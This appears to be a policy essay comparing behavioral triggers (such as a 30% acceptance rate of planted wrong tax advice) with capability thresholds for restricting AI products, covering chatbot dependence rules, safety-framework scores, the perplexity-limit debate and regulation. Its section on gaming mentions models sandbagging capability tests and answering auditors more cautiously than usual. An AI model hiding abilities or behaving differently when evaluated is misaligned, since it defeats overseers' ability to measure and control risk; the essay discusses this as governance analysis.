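A time limit is easy to implement and hard to dispute, and a mild response such as a reminder doesn't need a very accurate trigger. Suppose a chatbot harms 50 of every 1,000 users, and 40% of those 50 have sessions longer than two hours, compared with 10% of the other users. A reminder at two hours would reach 20 people whom the chatbot is harming and 95 whom it isn't. That seems acceptable for a message they can close in a second, but a lockout would inconvenience nearly five unharmed people for each person it might help.

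### The privacy cost of detecting dependence

A company can time how long people use a chatbot, but it has to analyze what they write to detect dependence or a crisis. OpenAI's estimate of how many users were too attached to ChatGPT relied on this kind of analysis. China's rules require providers to protect privacy while identifying users at risk, and also to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* questioned whether companies could respect users' privacy under the draft.

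Character.AI, which was in bankruptcy, planned to auction its platform on December 1, 2026, together with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats include conversations about mental health and relationships. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which they said had no safeguards for users (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

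Character.AI collected these chats by running an ordinary chatbot service, so the case doesn't show that monitoring laws create such archives. But a law that requires companies to look for dependence could lead them to also compile a list of the users they consider most vulnerable, and that list would be especially damaging if sold or stolen.

Legislators can reduce this risk. China's rules generally forbid providers to share users' conversations with third parties without clear consent, and they let users delete their chat histories. SB 243 bars companies from including personal information in their reports on crisis referrals. A law could also require companies to delete the record of each warning sign after responding to it and keep only the totals. Companies would still have to analyze conversations, so the intrusion is easier to justify for signs of suicide than for signs of mild attachment.

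Rules that apply only to minors create another privacy problem, because companies may have to check everyone's age. Ambrose suggests that parents could instead set a flag on a child's device, which apps would read without collecting identity documents. The flag would protect only children whose parents set it.

### Whether reminders change behavior

Most users already know that a chatbot isn't human, and knowing this didn't protect the participants in the French trial. Reminding them of it may help a child or a confused user who has come to believe the chatbot is a person, but it is unlikely to do much for someone who knows it is software and prefers it anyway. Ambrose also advises against relying on warning labels to educate users about harm.

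If a driver ignores several alerts, the car eventually stops, and a driver who does this repeatedly loses the driving assistance for the rest of the drive. Under the chatbot laws, an adult who dismisses the reminder only gets another reminder two or three hours later. Lawmakers could add stronger steps, such as a ten-minute pause after the second reminder. But people can easily switch to another chatbot, perhaps one with fewer safeguards, and cutting off someone in distress could do harm.

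Companies could find out fairly easily whether reminders work. Suppose 40% of people who reach two hours continue for at least another 30 minutes, and a company hopes a reminder will reduce this to 35%. It could show the reminder to a random half of them and compare the groups. With about 1,500 people per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot service could recruit that many within days, though it would need a longer study to find out whether people felt better or just came back the next morning. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar evidence when it questioned how the company had tested its new alerts on drivers. The chatbot laws in China, California and New York require reminders but don't require companies to test whether they work.

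## Behavioral and capability triggers compared

Behavioral and capability triggers differ partly in timing. The chatbot laws respond to people who already use a product, while companies designed capability thresholds to work before the public has the model. An early response matters more for some harms than for others.

### Timing

A company can run capability tests before release, and sometimes during training. It can also run a behavioral trial before release if the behavior appears quickly, such as following a wrong tax answer. Attachment to a chatbot develops more slowly, so a company may learn of it only from users whom the attachment has already harmed.

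For gradual harms, the delay is often tolerable. Suppose the tax adviser answers 1 million questions a month and gets 10% of them wrong. If users accept 35% of the wrong answers, they adopt 35,000 mistakes a month, which is 5,000 more than at the 30% limit. Two months of study before a restriction would allow about 10,000 extra mistakes. These mistakes are harmful, but many users can amend their returns and the company can compensate them. Karnofsky similarly argues that if criminals began to use AI for fraud on a large scale, early cases could lead banks to improve their detection before the damage became very large.

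Waiting is unacceptable for rare catastrophes, partly because a year without one is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that would cause one catastrophe per decade on average has a 90% chance (e^−0.1) of causing none in its first year. Even one that would cause three a year has a 5% chance (e^−3). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, if that were the only evidence.

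A regulator could count something more common, such as requests for help with weapons. Those counts might show where a company needs better safeguards. But one capable user could cause a catastrophe, and a careful one would disguise the request. Other users' behavior could stay the same until the attack. A developer therefore has to act on what the model makes possible, even though this will sometimes mean restricting a model that nobody would have misused.

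### Link to harm, precision and cost

A model's capability leads to harm only if someone gets access to the model, decides to use it and acts on its answer. A trial of the tax adviser directly measures whether people act on its answers, while a capability test would measure only how often the adviser is wrong or how persuasive it can be. User behavior can be a worse guide than capability to the risk of deliberate misuse, because a would-be attacker who trusts a model's mistakes is less dangerous.

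The margin of error in a behavioral trial is easy to calculate. With 1,000 participants, a measured rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of just under 3 percentage points. It is harder to know whether other users would behave the same way. With an automated capability test, a company can repeat the questions until the score is almost exact, but someone still has to judge what the score implies about a real attack. Anthropic had this difficulty with its uplift levels of 2.8 and 5.

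Testing a behavioral trigger can take more or less participant time than testing a capability trigger. If 1,000 people each spend 15 minutes on the tax adviser's trial, it takes 250 hours, about 1% of the paid hours in the eight-week biology trial. But a behavioral study of a rare effect like unhealthy attachment may need hundreds of thousands of users, while an automated capability test needs none.

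### Gaming and outside checks

A company can lower a behavioral rate by choosing skeptical participants or easy questions, and it can make a model look less capable by testing it half-heartedly. In capability tests, an advanced model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The people in a tax trial have no reason to protect the adviser, but a model that recognized the auditor's questions might answer them more cautiously than usual.

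Outsiders can repeat behavioral trials more easily than capability tests. An auditor can recruit participants and test the adviser as customers see it, but needs some help from the company to plant the wrong answers. A capability test for weapons often needs a version of the model without safeguards, and the company has good reason to keep some of the methods secret. Behavioral triggers lose most of this advantage if they depend on usage logs, which only the company holds.

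| | Behavioral trigger | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release for quick effects, afterwards for slow ones | Before release, sometimes during training |
| Link to harm | Close for everyday mistakes, unreliable for misuse | Closer for misuse, but depends on who gets access |
| Precision | Known margin of error, uncertain fit to other users | Exact scores are possible, but their meaning is uncertain |
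| Cost | Low for a simple trial, high for rare or slow effects | Low for automated tests, high for realistic trials |
| Gaming | Choice of participants, questions and product version | Weak testing, models that hide abilities |
| Outside checking | Fairly easy for a trial, hard for usage data | Needs special access and sometimes secret methods |

### How firm capability thresholds are

A defender of capability thresholds might say that they are at least firm, whereas human behavior varies too much for a strict rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of whether the thresholds are firm in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For the research organization SaferAI, they assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

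Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% for not mentioning the subject and 50% for covering it moderately well with important gaps. Firm commitments earn more than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within each of four dimensions, which count equally toward the total. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analyzing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an overall score of 34%.

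That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of what one framework lacks already exists in another.

Stelling and colleagues also scored how well companies quantified their risk indicators, the measurements that are supposed to trigger safeguards. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or below. Many used terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception, with a threshold for AI that achieves a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

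These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also reward a company for having a threshold, even one that is far too lenient. A rule to restrict the tax adviser only if users accept more than 95% of its wrong advice would be precise but almost useless. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some results are also out of date, since the assessment covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

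Even a numerical threshold isn't firm if the company can remove it. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, released in August, omitted the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for automated research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress, but a later version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Either company may have had a good reason, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

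Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety policy. The log, which *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces, shows that Anthropic revised its thresholds in March, June and July 2026. The last two revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. But the log was a poor substitute for comparing the texts, and the earlier versions were no longer on the hosting site when the researchers collected the document.

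Some thresholds also rise when competitors release riskier models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing a new model with existing models, rather than with what people can do without AI, can gradually normalize intolerable risks. Suppose companies accept any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten increases of 10%, the accepted risk would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), although each increase looked small. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that the companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit.

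Capability thresholds have still affected decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's delay of Astra were substantial. But companies have used the thresholds as prompts for judgment and adjusted them along the way, so the variability of human behavior is a weak reason to prefer capability thresholds to behavioral ones.

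### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more exact measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

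Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

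Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

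#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The measure does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

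| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit on the switch rate has a similar flaw, because it can restrict a better tax adviser and allow a worse one.

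According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argues that a company could easily game the number by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, the company could alter the model's output so that every correct word received 10% less probability and nonsense words received the difference. Perplexity would rise by about 11% (1/0.9), and the company could undo the change whenever it wanted the model's full ability.

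A limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Kaplan says there is evidence that flaws in Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

#### Whether a gameable limit is still useful

Kaplan's objections are strong, but they don't settle whether a perplexity limit would be better than none. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more favorable in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Their example of gaming the limit is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect that competent auditors with access to the training methods and data would notice anything so blatant, and that companies could amend the standard over time. They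 also consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly calls perplexity useful but incomplete and notes that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results.

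Perplexity is easy to game because a company can change the number without changing what the model can do for its users. The tax adviser's trial is harder to game if an auditor runs it on the product as sold. To lower the rate, the company would have to change something participants see, such as the wording of the answers. If the change stays in the product, real users benefit too.

The two kinds of limit also have different effects while they apply. Larsen and colleagues worry that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods, then advance very quickly once it ended. Restricting a tax adviser carries little of this risk, because the company has to fix the problem before the restriction ends.

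### Three positions

Nobody appears to have adopted a binding behavioral trigger for a whole AI product yet. The best argument for one starts with the company's incentives. A company that earns money from an AI adviser will always find some explanation for a bad result, such as unusual participants or a better version on the way, and some of these explanations will be true. If the company is free to decide on restrictions after seeing the data, outsiders can't tell a good explanation from an excuse. Fixing the rule in advance also makes any later weakening of it visible. A fixed rule will sometimes restrict a product that should have stayed available, but a company can recover from a short, narrow restriction, while users may never learn that they followed bad advice.

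Supporters of an alert that compels a review can answer that the cause of a behavioral result is rarely clear from the number alone. A rate of 33% might reflect a bad batch of questions, or users who would have made more mistakes without the adviser. Experts can look into this before anyone loses a useful product. The drug regulator used this kind of judgment when it approved the contraceptive Opill, which a strict rule would have kept from people who needed it. OpenAI already uses capability scores this way, to prompt reviews by its Safety Advisory Group. An alert also works for contested measures such as emotional reliance, where experts don't agree on how much is too much. But the review has to have a deadline and the company has to publish its reasons, or it could simply ignore the alert.

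The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come closest to relying on capability thresholds alone, although these companies handle lesser harms through other policies. The best argument for this position is that regulators have few experts and companies have limited patience for binding rules, so both should concentrate on irreversible harms. Karnofsky argues that, in principle, the damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to beneficial uses. Testing every product on thousands of people could fail that standard, because courts and consumer protection agencies already deal with bad advice and a company can usually fix a misleading feature within days.

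It would be a mistake to apply any one of these positions to every harm.

 

Capability thresholds are the right tool for preventing catastrophes, but on their own they leave ordinary harms to lawsuits that may take years. A binding trigger makes sense where the right answer is clear and the restriction is mild, as with the tax adviser. An alert is safer where experts disagree about the measure or where a restriction could itself hurt people.

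### Who could enforce a trigger

A company can enforce its own rule and act faster than anyone else because it controls the product, but it also bears any losses from acting. A public promise has somewhat more force if breaking it has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a large AI developer's own safety framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a promise about tax advice.

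A business customer can put the rule into a contract. For example, a chain of tax offices that licenses the adviser for its staff could reserve the right to plant errors, suspend payment if staff accept more than 30% of them, and cancel if the company doesn't fix the problem within 60 days. This requires no legislation, and the chain can catch the planted errors before they reach a client. But the contract protects only that chain's clients, and a small office may have no power to negotiate. Members of the public can't realistically bargain over the terms of an app.

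A regulator can protect everyone if the law gives it the power. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is close to a behavioral trigger. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

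A trial with a comparison group could help prove that a system distorted people's decisions, but the law sets no rate at which the ban applies. The ban also wouldn't cover an AI tax adviser that makes unintentional errors, even if users accepted all of them.

The Act's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks they must assess. A company could offer a behavioral trial as evidence, though the Code doesn't set a limit like 30%.

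Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers are strong enough to enforce a trigger, but they apply to general-purpose models. If a separate company built the tax adviser on someone else's model, national authorities would be more likely than the Commission to deal with the adviser.

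The United States had no comparable federal law as of December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
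| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals cover frontier models, so even if one passes, a rule for a tax adviser would probably need a different legal basis. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could still write such a rule.

### A specimen rule

Here is a version of the 30% rule that a tax authority could enforce if a legislature gave it the power.

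| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of participants who follow one planted wrong answer, including those who already believed it |
| Population | 1,000 adults who prepare their own taxes, 600 of them novices and 400 experienced, using the adviser as sold |
| Alert level | If more than 250 follow the wrong answer (25%), the company must publish an explanation and a plan within 30 days |
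| Restriction level | If more than 300 follow it (30%), the auditor runs a confirmation study with 1,000 new people in the same proportions and new questions |
| Decision | The restriction applies if more than 600 of the 2,000 people in both studies follow wrong answers |
| Deadline | The auditor reports within 45 days of the first result, and any restriction starts 7 days later. It also starts if the company obstructs the study |
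| Restriction | The public version only links to official guidance. Accountants keep full access |
| Lifting | After the company changes the adviser, 270 or fewer of 1,000 new participants follow the wrong answer. The company gets one attempt per change, and the auditor publishes every result |
| Enforcer | The tax authority chooses the auditor and orders the restriction |

The auditor should run the first study in the fall, so any restriction begins before most people file. A new study is due every year and whenever the company replaces the underlying model. The auditor also checks a sample of ordinary answers, because the 30% limit assumes the adviser is wrong about 10% of the time.

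The confirmation study prevents many false alarms and rarely lets a clearly bad adviser escape.

| True rate | Chance that the first study exceeds 30% | Chance of restriction after both studies |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 7% | 1% |
| 29% | 23% | 10% |
| 30% | 49% | 36% |
| 32% | 91% | 90% |
| 35% | over 99% | over 99% |

#### A borderline result

Suppose 312 of the 1,000 people in the first study follow the wrong answer. That is above both levels, so the company has to publish its explanation and the auditor starts the confirmation study. In that study, 291 people follow the wrong answer. The total is 603 of 2,000, or 30.15%, and the tax authority restricts the adviser.

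The company has two reasonable complaints. The rate in the confirmation study was below 30%, and the verdict would have been different if three fewer people had followed the wrong answer. The 95% interval for the combined rate runs from about 28% to 32%, so the studies don't prove that the true rate is above the limit.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks. The two studies are the same size, so the new one is no more accurate than the old one, and discarding the first result would give the company a second chance that users don't get. Running a second study only after a high first result does bias the process somewhat against the company. But an adviser with a low first result avoids restriction without a second study, which is why one with a true rate of exactly 30% is restricted only 36% of the time.

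The complaint about three people applies to any rule with a cutoff. A legislature could instead require proof of a breach. This adviser would then stay on sale, but so would many worse ones. The legislature could also let the tax authority use its judgment in close cases, but the company would then argue that 31% was close, and later that 32% was too. The specimen rule accepts an arbitrary cutoff and limits the damage by keeping the restriction narrow. If the total had been 600, the company would still have had to publish an explanation and a plan, because the first result exceeded the alert level.

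The delay before the restriction also does little harm when the result is this close to the threshold. If users ask 1 million questions a month and 10% of the answers are wrong, an acceptance rate of 30.15% means about 150 more accepted mistakes a month than a rate of 30%. If the first study had found a rate of 45%, there would have been about 15,000 more a month, and a legislature might want a much shorter deadline for results like that.

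The company is unlikely to get the restriction lifted unless it lowers the true rate. If it changes only the color of a button and the true rate stays at 30%, it has about a 2% chance of passing the new study. If it rewrites the answers and the true rate falls to 25%, its chance is about 93%.
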